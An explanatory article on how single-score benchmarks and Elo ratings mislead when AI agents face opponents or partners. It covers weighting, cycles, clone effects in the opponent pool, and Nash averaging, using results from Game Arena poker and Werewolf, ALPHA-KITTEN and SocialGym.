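# What single-score benchmarks miss when AI systems interact with other agents

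## What a single score assumes when other agents are involved

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and many publish the results as a leaderboard, which ranks the systems from best to worst. The ranking is usually based on a single score that summarizes a system's results over many tasks, opponents or partners. When a system works alone, for instance on repairing software, the score depends on the system, the choice of tasks and some luck. But many jobs involve another party. A customer-service system needs the customer to answer its questions, a game-playing system has an opponent, and a system that buys supplies has to agree on a price with a seller. In these cases, the score also depends on who the other party was and how that party behaved.

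An agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps, using what it learns from one action to pick the next. Most current agents consist of a language model and the software around it, which Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. The harness controls what the model sees, carries out its commands and checks its work. It affects performance enough that a score should be attributed to the model and harness together. The survey found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored from 64.7% to 78.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, depending on the harness.

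The most common single score for agents is the task-success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system completes, as judged by the benchmark's own test. *APEX-Agents* (2026), for example, has 480 tasks, and an attempt passes only if the output meets every criterion for the task. Each agent attempts each task eight times, and the leaderboard shows the unweighted average of the 480 resulting pass rates. This average estimates how likely the agent is to pass a randomly chosen task from the benchmark in a single run.

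Guo and colleagues write that most public agent leaderboards "still rank systems by a single outcome-centric score". Their examples are SWE-bench, which reports the percentage of real software issues that an agent resolves, and Terminal-Bench, which reports completed tasks. Eleven of the sixteen agent benchmarks tabulated in their survey use the rate of tasks completed, passed or resolved as the primary metric, three of them alongside a second measure such as cost. The researchers object to this and ask for measures of reliability, efficiency, latency, safety and process quality as well. None of these measures concerns who else took part. That omission is harmless for the coding, terminal and web benchmarks that the survey examines in detail, because the agent works alone in them.

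### Interactive and strategic settings

A counterpart is any other agent or person whose behaviour affects the tested agent's result. A test can include a counterpart without testing how well an agent deals with others. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes, each rewarded with the average of their two results. An agent that always finds the exit gets full marks if its partner also gets out and half marks if its partner never does, even though neither agent can see or influence the other. The researchers therefore measure separately how much an agent's actions and its rewards change when its counterparts are replaced with different ones. In the maze example, only the rewards change.

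A setting is interactive when the agent's result depends on how a counterpart responds to what the agent does. It is strategic when the counterpart also has its own aims and chooses its behaviour by anticipating the agent's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates a strategic setting with a river and three bridges. One bridge is safe, one lies under falling rocks and one has cobras on it. An ordinary traveller can study the rocks and cobras, estimate the risks (say 10% and 20%) and decide. A fugitive whose armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank has a harder problem because the pursuer, unlike the rocks and cobras, can anticipate the fugitive's reasoning. Any good reason for the fugitive to choose a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

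Three cases show where the line falls. The first is a scripted customer: a program that gives its order number when the agent asks for it and hangs up after three irrelevant questions. The setting is interactive, since an agent that asks good questions gets further. It is not strategic, because the script has no aims and makes no guesses about what the agent will try next. With enough test calls a developer could write down everything it will ever do. (If the script recites the same lines whatever the agent says, the setting is not even interactive.)

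How strategic a chess game is depends on the opponent as well as the rules. A chess opponent wins only if the agent loses, and a competent one picks each move by working through the agent's possible replies. Against a program that picks legal moves at random, the agent still has to respond to each move, but it has no strategy to anticipate. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use this contrast to build a rough measure of anticipation. They compare what an agent earns against a purposeful counterpart with what it earns against a random one, but concede that a proper formalisation is "very elusive".

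A bargaining partner is strategic too. A seller who hears a high first offer may conclude that the buyer can pay more, and a buyer who expects this will start low. Unlike chess players, the two sides share an interest because both would usually prefer some deal to none. A language model that plays the customer in a benchmark falls somewhere between a script and a bargainer, depending on the goals it is instructed to pursue.

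### Payoffs and kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic settings, calls each such setting a game. A payoff is the number each participant receives at the end of a game or task. For example, the fugitive at the river gets 1 for a safe crossing and 0 otherwise.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, because the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose a seller will accept anything above $60 for an item and a buyer will pay anything up to $100. At a price of $70, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $30. At $90, the seller gains $30 and the buyer gains $10. Without a deal, neither gains anything. Every deal creates the same $40 to divide, so both sides want a deal but disagree about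 the price. Most situations outside board games are mixed-motive. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on the economist Thomas Schelling credits him with turning attention away from games like chess by stressing that almost all decision problems with several people mix common and conflicting interests.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each suspect gets a payoff of 2 if both confess and 3 if both refuse. If only one confesses, that one goes free with a payoff of 4 and the other gets 0. Both confessing is an equilibrium, because a suspect who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Both would do better if they both refused, but that is not an equilibrium,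 because either one could then move from 3 to 4 by confessing.

Many games have more than one equilibrium. In the game Hi-lo, two players each choose between two options. They get 10 each if both choose the first, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 10 with a partner who does the same and 0 with a partner who chooses the second, so its score is meaningful only if the partner is specified.

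### The score as a weighted average

A single score gets around this by averaging over partners as well as tasks. In general form:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t}\sum_{b} w(t)\, m(b)\, s(a,t,b)$$

- $S(a)$ is the single score of agent $a$, meaning model and harness together.
- $t$ stands for a task, and $w(t)$ is the share of the total weight that the task carries. The shares add up to 1.
- $b$ stands for a counterpart, and $m(b)$ is the share of play with that counterpart. These shares also add up to 1. The set of counterparts, with the share of play given to each, is the pool.
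- $s(a,t,b)$ is the expected result: the average that agent $a$ would get on task $t$ with counterpart $b$ over many repetitions.

The task-success rate in *APEX-Agents* is a special case. Every $w(t)$ equals 1/480, the eight attempts per task provide an estimate of $s$, and $m(b)$ drops out because there is no counterpart to vary.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo proposed a formula of this kind as a definition of social intelligence. It multiplies a weight for each environment, a weight for each line-up of other agents and the agent's expected reward. A fuller version also includes a weight for the agent's position, which matters when buyer and seller, or White and Black, face different prospects. This formula and the one above both give a counterpart the same weight in every task. If a tough negotiator appears only in the car-buying tasks, an evaluator needs a separate weight for each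 combination of task and counterpart.

Because $S$ is an average over games, it is also meaningful only when the sizes of the payoffs, and not just their order, mean something. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 only rank the outcomes. Replacing them with 400, 3, 2 and 0 would keep the same ranking but make the average very different.

Computing $S$ requires choosing weights, and equal weights are also a choice. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, shows how weighting tasks differently can change a ranking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, and some repositories supply many more issues than others. If every issue counts equally, a submission built on the model Claude 4.5 Opus scores 79.2% and one built on Doubao-Seed-Code scores 78.8%. If every repository counts equally, the Doubao-Seed-Code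 submission leads by 78.0% to 76.8%. Neither order is secure, because each reweighted score is uncertain by several points in either direction. Among the 45 pairs of top-ten submissions, Huang found a stable winner in only 5 and classed 39 as too close to separate under the paper's rule.

The weights on counterparts can matter in the same way. In a hypothetical example with no statistical noise, agents X and Y each do the same task with two partners, one easy to work with and one hard.

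| | Easy partner | Hard partner | Even mix | Three easy to one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 80 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| Agent Y | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 53.75 |

With an even mix, Y leads by 52.5 to 50. With three easy partners to every hard one, X leads by 65 to 53.75, though neither agent has changed. Huang suggests asking how far the weights on tasks would have to move before a lead disappears, and the same calculation works for partners. If $p$ is the share of play with the easy partner, X scores $20 + 60p$ and Y scores $50 + 5p$. These are equal at $p = 6/11$, or about 54.5%, so moving less than five percentage points of play from the hard partner to the easy one would erase Y's lead in the even mix.

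The right mix depends on who the agent will meet in use, which the table doesn't show. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* when they combine measures such as capability, safety and efficiency. They prefer to report the measures separately. If a decision calls for one number, they want evaluators to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. They offer no default weights because the right ones vary with the context. The same rule would suit the weights on a pool.

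### What the reading takes for granted

$S$ correctly summarizes the games or tasks that went into it, using the weights that someone chose. People usually want to read it as a measure of how good the system is, which requires six further assumptions, and there is no settled convention for reporting them. A call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

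1. Ratings predict pairings. Where the score is a rating from head-to-head games, such as an Elo rating, the gap between two agents' ratings predicts who will win when those two meet.
2. The ranking survives a change of pool. Other counterparts, or the same ones in other proportions, would leave the agents in the same order. X and Y are a case where this fails.
3. The average is the right statistic. An agent with a higher average is the better choice, however badly it does against particular counterparts.
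4. Test counterparts resemble later ones. The partners, opponents or customers in the evaluation behave like those the agent will meet afterwards.
5. The agent's own payoff is what matters. In the bargaining example, a seller's agent that gets $90 scores three times as much as one that gets $70 (a gain of 30 against 10), although buyer and seller together gain 40 either way.
6. The number records play and not the apparatus. Differences in score come from the agents' decisions, and not from the luck of the draw or from how the testing software handles a move that it cannot read.

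Averaging scores over different games also assumes that results in chess, in bargaining and in a cooperative task measure one ability. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, give some reason to question this. They ran 34 language models through a business simulation used in teaching, in which the player divides a research budget between an established technology and a new one over eight periods. Scores rose with newer models for a while and then fell. OpenAI's small o3-mini came first, while the later GPT-5, a leader on many other benchmarks, scored below the average of past MBA students. The scoring formula partly explains this, because it combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. The later models made high profits but neglected the new technology, so they would have done better under a formula that gave more weight to profit.

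## When one rating can and cannot predict who beats whom

Leaderboards for head-to-head games often publish an Elo rating, which is one number per player, fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Arpad Elo developed the system for chess, and it has since spread to Go, sports, video games and language models. If agent $i$ has rating $r_i$ and agent $j$ has rating $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

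$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings predict an even match. An agent rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of games, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes nothing.

The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player one fixed strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two strengths. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, describe the usual view of Elo as a running estimate of those strengths. After each game, the rating of agent $i$ changes by

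$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})$$

and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. $S_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if $i$ lost, and $K$ is a step size, traditionally 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and drops about 20 by losing. An evaluator who already has all the results can skip the updates and fit every rating at once, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable.

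*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock, paper, scissors to show how badly Elo ratings can predict who beats whom. Suppose three agents each always play a different move, and each pair meets equally often. Each agent always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so it wins half its games. Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which happens here when all three ratings are equal. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, although every pairing has a certain winner. More games would not help, because the ratings reflect how many games each agent wins in total, not whom it beats.

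### The condition on the odds

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The corresponding Elo lead is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and a 99% win rate to a lead of 798.

Differences in Elo rating add up. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A must lead C by 140, which predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. A 70-point lead means odds of about 1.5 to 1, so A's odds against C are about 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The first two rating differences therefore determine Elo's prediction for the third pairing.

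Balduzzi and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let $L_{ij}$ be the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$, meaning the logarithm of the true odds. A set of ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities only if, for every trio of agents $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0$$

Such ratings exist whenever the condition holds for all trios. Rock, paper and scissors fail it. If each winning move wins 99% of the time (a certain win would have infinite log-odds), the log-odds around the trio sum to about 2,395 Elo points instead of zero.

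Elo requires results to be additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. A cycle, in which three or more agents beat each other in a circle, always breaks this condition, but results without a cycle can break it too. Results are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, where "beats" means winning more than half the games. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 99% of the time. These results are transitive but not additive, because the first two win rates imply that A leads C by about 140 Elo points, while the third implies 798. Elo ratings fitted to equal numbers of games between each pair would predict 72%, 72% and 87% instead of 60%, 60% and 99%. The favourite in each pair would be correct, but each probability would be off by 12 percentage points.

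A bigger departure from additivity can also make the rating order wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, construct a family of three-player games in which this happens. In one, player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Over an even round robin, player 1 wins 55% of its games and player 2 wins 70% (the average of 45% and 95%), so Elo rates player 2 highest. In general, if player 1 beats the others with probability $\gamma$ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$, the rating order is wrong whenever $\gamma < (1+\delta)/3$. When $\delta$ is 95%, this means every $\gamma$ below 65%.

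Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reader wants from the rating. Player 2 does win more games against this field, but the rating wrongly predicts who would win a match between players 1 and 2.

### A transitive part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues split any table of log-odds into two parts. In the transitive part, each agent gets a rating equal to its average log-odds against the whole field, counting a zero for itself. The cyclic part is whatever these ratings leave unexplained. For the trio with win rates of 60%, 60% and 99%, A's rating is 290, B's is 0 and C's is −290. In Elo points, rounded, the split is:

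| Pairing | Actual lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (60%) | 70 | 290 | −219 |
| B over C (60%) | 70 | 290 | −219 |
| A over C (99%) | 798 | 579 | 219 |

The last column favours B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a circle. Yet the actual results contain no circle, since A beats everyone and C loses to everyone. "Cyclic part" is therefore a slightly misleading name for everything that is not additive, and finding one does not prove that any agents beat each other in a circle. For rock, paper and scissors, the transitive part is zero and the cyclic part is the whole table. (A fitted Elo rating matches total wins instead of averaging log-odds, so it agrees exactly with the transitive part only when the condition above holds.)

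Multidimensional Elo puts some of the cyclic part back. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating $r$ and two further numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the predicted log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

The added term changes sign when the agents swap places, because one agent's advantage is the other's disadvantage. For rock, paper and scissors, one can treat $(x, y)$ as a position on a map and place the three agents at equal distances around a circle. Each agent then gets the same bonus against the agent it beats and the same penalty against the agent it loses to. More complicated patterns need more pairs of numbers. The drawback is that the agents no longer have a single ranking, because an agent's chance of winning depends on where its opponent is on the map.

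Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on results from Go. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which quickly play a position out to the end. The data covered seven versions of AlphaGo with different combinations of these components, plus Zen, an older commercial program. The version with only a value network, the version with only a policy network, and Zen formed a cycle in which each beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

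| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. Part of this improvement is expected, because multidimensional Elo uses up to 24 numbers to fit only 28 pairings among the eight programs. The example shows that one number per program cannot describe these results, but it is too small to show that three numbers per program would predict new ones.

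Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, had already found the cycle in the same data. It appeared only when they added Zen, a program of unrelated design, to the AlphaGo versions. The full AlphaGo, with both networks and rollouts, still beat every other program, so the cycle did not affect which program was best. The cycle may also be less certain than the table suggests. The pairings whose game counts they report had between 63 and 133 games each. At 100 games, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which makes Zen's edge over the value network the least certain result in the cycle.

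When the log-odds do not add up, the final ratings also depend partly on which pairings the organiser chooses. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that in every such case at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings, even with unlimited games. They also prove that the final ratings are unique for any one fixed schedule that connects all the players. If rock, paper and scissors again have 99% win rates, but rock and paper never meet, rock's rating settles 798 points above that of scissors, which settles 798 points above that of paper. Rock ends up about 1,600 points ahead of paper, even though it would lose to paper 99% of the time.

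### How one rating does on real games

Bertrand and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to multidimensional Elo for games that are transitive but not additive. They give each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$, and predict the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ as $v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$. The stronger player is always the favourite. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's games are closer to coin flips. In the three-player example, player 1 gets the highest strength and the lowest consistency, which matches the results.

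To test the method, they took tables of results between game-playing programs, hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. Their method predicted the hidden results better than Elo across the whole collection. The gains were largest for games known to be cyclic, such as Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and Colonel Blotto (in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields).

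They also analysed human play, using more than 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess and 1.7 million games of the strategy video game StarCraft II. Most pairs of players had met rarely or never, so the researchers kept only pairs who had played each other many times and varied the threshold. In chess, the largest component of the results was fully transitive once each pair had more than 80 games. The StarCraft results were less transitive, even with a threshold of 200 games, which fits the common view among players that StarCraft has more rock-paper-scissors cycles. However, the method classifies a game by its largest component, so a "transitive" game may still contain smaller cycles. The human data also come from strong players, and the threshold selects pairs who play each other often.

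The best case for keeping one rating comes from Tang and colleagues. They first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model was true of eight datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They fitted ratings to one part of the games and checked whether those ratings improved predictions in the other part, beyond ratings fitted to that part itself. If the model were true, there would be no improvement. There was some in all eight datasets, so the model is false for each of them. But with this much data, even a small departure from the model is enough to reject it, and the test does not measure how much the departure worsens predictions.

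The predictions better show how much is lost by using a single rating. The researchers had several rating systems forecast each game from the games before it, then scored the forecasts with a standard loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. In tennis, Elo scored 0.624 and multidimensional Elo 0.637. A system that used only each pair's past record against each other scored 0.682, barely better than always predicting 50%. In seven of the eight datasets, the best forecasts came from a system that gives each player a single strength, either Elo or the related systems Glicko and TrueSkill, which also track how uncertain each rating is.

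Simpler rating systems usually predict better because data is scarce. The chess dataset has 185,000 players with an average of 125 games each, so almost all possible pairs have never played each other. A system with few numbers per player learns them quickly, and its wrong assumption causes less error than the richer system's slow learning. Hearthstone was the exception, with 27 players and over 4,600 games each, and there multidimensional Elo did better, scoring 0.685 against 0.690 (lower is better). Tang and colleagues also found in simulations that richer systems do better on non-additive games once each player has enough of them. Chatbot Arena has plenty of data too, with 129 models and about 23,000 votes per model, but all five systems finished within 0.002 of each other, so a single rating predicts those votes almost as well as the richer systems do.

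Unlike online chess, a tournament organised to compare AI agents usually has a few dozen agents at most, and every pair can play hundreds of games. The organiser can then measure each pairing directly instead of estimating it from a rating. Elo's advantage with scarce data no longer applies, and the important question is how often the measured winner differs from the one the rating predicts.

### Cycles among AI agents

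Some cycles appear by luck alone. If three agents are equally good, chance decides each of the three pairings, which gives eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. A tournament among equals would therefore show cycles in a quarter of its trios, however many games each pair played. Among agents of nearly equal strength, luck produces fewer cycles as the number of games grows, so a count of cycles means little unless we also know how many games each pair played.

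The strongest evidence that cycles matter comes from *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), which trained agents to play the two-player version of Exploding Kittens. In this card game, a player who draws the one exploding card without holding a "Defuse" card loses. Luck plays a large part, and neither player sees the other's hand. The five training recipes differed in which older agents the new ones first learned to copy and which opponents they then practised against. The 50 best agents played a round robin of 612,500 games, 500 per pairing, and each agent moved first in half of its games. The top 20 then met again in a playoff with 2,000 games per pairing.

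In the round robin, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents were cycles. That is below the 25% expected if the agents were equally strong, so some of these cycles may be luck. In 26 of the 190 pairings among these agents, the lower-rated agent won by enough that the 95% confidence interval excluded an even match. If the higher-rated agent had been the true favourite in every pairing, luck should have produced about five such upsets at most.

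The playoff's win-loss records provide another check on the cycles. In any trio that is not a cycle, exactly one agent beats both of the others. An agent with $w$ wins does this in $w(w-1)/2$ trios. Across the 20 records, which range from 4 to 19 wins, these add up to 1,035 of the 1,140 trios. The remaining 105, or about 9%, must be cycles. With four times as many games per pairing, the share of cycles fell from 15% to 9%. Some of the original cycles were probably noise, and a few of the remaining ones may be too, but most survived.

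Ananda Kumar also ranked the agents by Elo-style rating and by the number of opponents they beat. The two rankings had different leaders. One was a specialist that beat some opponents by large margins and lost to others, and the other was a generalist that narrowly beat nearly everyone.

| | Games won | Opponents beaten | Rank by rating | Rank by opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, round robin | 58.5% | 38 of 49 | 1 | 8 |
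| Generalist, round robin | 57.0% | 47 of 49 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialist, playoff | 53.9% | 8 of 19 | 2 | 9 |
| Generalist, playoff | 54.5% | 19 of 19 | 1 | 1 |

In the round robin, the specialist won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The generalist won between 49% and 70% of its games against each opponent. In the playoff, the specialist had the second-highest rating of 20 agents but lost more matches than it won.

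This reversal can happen without a cycle, as in the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, where a player with big wins overtakes one that never loses. The generalist beat all 19 opponents in the playoff, so it cannot belong to any cycle, just as the full AlphaGo was above the cycle in the Go data. The cycles are among the other agents and make their order uncertain. How common cycles are may also depend on which agents were in the playoff. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe with only one random seed, and nine of the 20 playoff agents came from a single recipe, many of them saved at different points of the same training run.

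The evidence against cycles comes from Game Arena, Kaggle's platform on which language models play games against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games, chess, poker and Werewolf, each of which has its own kind of score. Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who know each other and eliminate one player each night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. Each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

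Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. No game was one-on-one, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted a win for one model over another whenever the first scored higher than the second in the same game. They added up these wins across all games and roles, and the totals contained no cycles. Ranking the models by Elo, by the number of opponents beaten and by a voting method called Ranked Pairs gave the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first and GPT-5 mini last.

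They then checked how the number of cycles depended on the amount of data by randomly sampling games with replacement. Samples as large as the full set contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two. With so few games, luck can reverse the order of models that are almost tied, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, whose Elo ratings were 124 and 122. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 games could have reported cycles that do not appear in the full data.

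The Werewolf results are compatible with the card-game results because the two designs measure different things. In Exploding Kittens, the agents play one-on-one, so a style that works especially well against one opponent directly affects the results of that pairing. In Werewolf, the same advantage would be diluted, because the opponent is one of seven other players and may be on the same side, and everyone on a team wins or loses together. Averaged over many line-ups, comparing two models comes close to comparing their overall win rates, which are single numbers and so cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Werewolf data are therefore good evidence that a single ranking describes how much each model helps its team win, but weak evidence about how two of these models would do in a game against each other.

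The two studies also differed in how close their agents were in strength. A cyclic part worth 30 Elo points can change who wins when the ratings are 10 points apart, but not when they are 200 points apart. The eight Werewolf models' ratings spanned 151 points. The 20 playoff agents were the best of 50, and the ten with the most match wins each won between 49.7% and 54.5% of their games, so they were within roughly 35 points of each other. Selecting only the top agents removes most of the differences a rating can measure but leaves the cyclic part, so the rating is least reliable for choosing among the leaders.

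## How the pool of opponents changes a ranking

An agent's average result depends on which other agents are in the pool, even when luck plays no part. In the rock, paper, scissors example, each of the three agents averages 50%. If a second agent that always plays rock joins the pool, and a draw counts as half a win, the paper agent's average against the other three rises to about 67% and the scissors agent's falls to about 33%, while both rock agents average 50%.

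| | Average with one rock | Average with two rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 67% |
| Rock | 50% | 50% |
| Scissors | 50% | 33% |

Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. They tie, with one win and one loss each. Adding a second agent that always plays rock puts paper first, because paper now beats two of its three opponents, although none of the original agents has changed how it plays. Elo ratings fitted to these results put paper 92 points above rock and 183 above scissors, which predicts that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, when it actually always loses. An organiser who kept adding rocks could push paper's average win rate as close to 100% as they liked.

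The second rock is a clone, an agent that behaves like one already in the evaluation. Clones can distort ratings even without a cycle. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, fitted Elo ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because close games against B now make up most of the data.

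Public leaderboards contain many near-clones, since developers often enter several versions of a model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how much copies could change rankings, using over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For each model, they found the competitor whose copies would help it most and added ten copies with identical results. A model gains from copies of an opponent that it beats more heavily than its rivals do. The typical gain was one to seven places, and the largest took a model from 19th to 4th. These figures are close to a worst case because they chose the copies to help, and an accidental cluster of similar models would usually have a smaller effect.

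A developer can also gain by entering its own model twice. In simulations based on Arena data, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that a second copy raised some models by an average of around eight places on leaderboards such as coding, where many scores were nearly equal. The best and worst models gained little. This result counts the better-placed copy, so part of the gain comes from having a second chance at a lucky score.

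Replacing every opponent can change the ranking completely. Ananda Kumar found almost no correlation (−0.12) between how the 20 playoff agents in *ALPHA-KITTEN* ranked against each other and how they ranked against two language models.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten language models on 18 competitive games, including games of bargaining, bluffing and hidden roles. Because a model's score depends on which opponents it plays, the models played a round robin in which all pairs met about equally often. This gives each opponent about the same weight, but the scores still depend on which ten models were chosen.

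### Winnings, matches and opponents beaten

Game Arena's poker tournament shows how much a single member of the pool can matter. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands per pairing and 900,000 in all. To reduce the effect of luck, they dealt every sequence of hands twice and swapped the players' cards the second time. The main score is average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). The researchers also reported the share of matches each model won against each opponent.

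| | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Rank by winnings | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 2 | 7 of 9, and one tie |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 10 | 2 of 9 |

Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high winnings to large margins against weaker opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most lopsided result in the tournament. Its third place is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its winnings (+15 to +39) overlaps that of Claude Opus 4.5 in fourth place (+12 to +24).

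GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Differences in playing style may explain these wins. The player who acts first can raise immediately and collect the forced bets if the opponent folds. GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands where it acted first, and the two Gemini models folded to such raises more often than any other model (34% of the time for Flash and 44% for Pro). GPT-5 mini would probably have won more matches in a pool with more opponents like these.

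Poker is zero-sum, so the ten models' average winnings add up to zero. GPT-5 mini lost so much that the other nine averaged a profit of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without GPT-5 mini, those nine would have averaged zero. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made a profit of 5.5 in this pool, but that was below the average for the nine.

Average winnings estimate how much an agent would make against an opponent drawn at random from the pool. The share of matches won estimates how often it would finish ahead. The number of opponents beaten counts those in the pool it is favoured to beat. These measures can differ widely. An agent that takes 100 chips from one opponent and loses 5 to each of eight others averages a profit of 6.7 chips per opponent but beats only one of the nine.

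Average winnings are the most relevant measure for someone who will play for money against a similar pool. They also match the models' goal, since the models were instructed to maximize expected winnings and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. For predicting which of two models would win a match, the results between those two are more relevant. Adding copies of a player to the pool can distort any of the three measures. For example, with two rocks in the pool, paper also leads on opponents beaten because it beats both.

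### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

An organiser could remove clones by hand, but would have to decide how similar two agents must be to count as one. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to make the adjustment automatically. It treats the evaluation itself as a game:

1. Put the log-odds $L_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ into a table.
2. Imagine two players who each pick an agent from the table, possibly at random with chosen probabilities. A player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other player's agent.
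3. Find an equilibrium of this game. It gives a weight $p_j$ to each agent $j$, such that no other mix of agents has an advantage over this one on average. If there are several equilibria, take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against the weighted pool:

$$n_i = \sum_j p_j L_{ij}$$

When the pool has one rock, one paper and one scissors, with the same 99% win rates as before, each gets a weight of 1/3 and a rating of zero. If a second rock joins, each rock gets a weight of 1/6, paper and scissors keep their 1/3, and all the ratings stay at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies never changes the ratings.

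If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents in the poker match results, so every other model's rating would depend only on its matches against GPT-5.2. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each won 42% of those matches, so they would tie, although o3's average winnings were much higher. The other 36 pairings, totaling 720,000 hands, would not affect the ratings.

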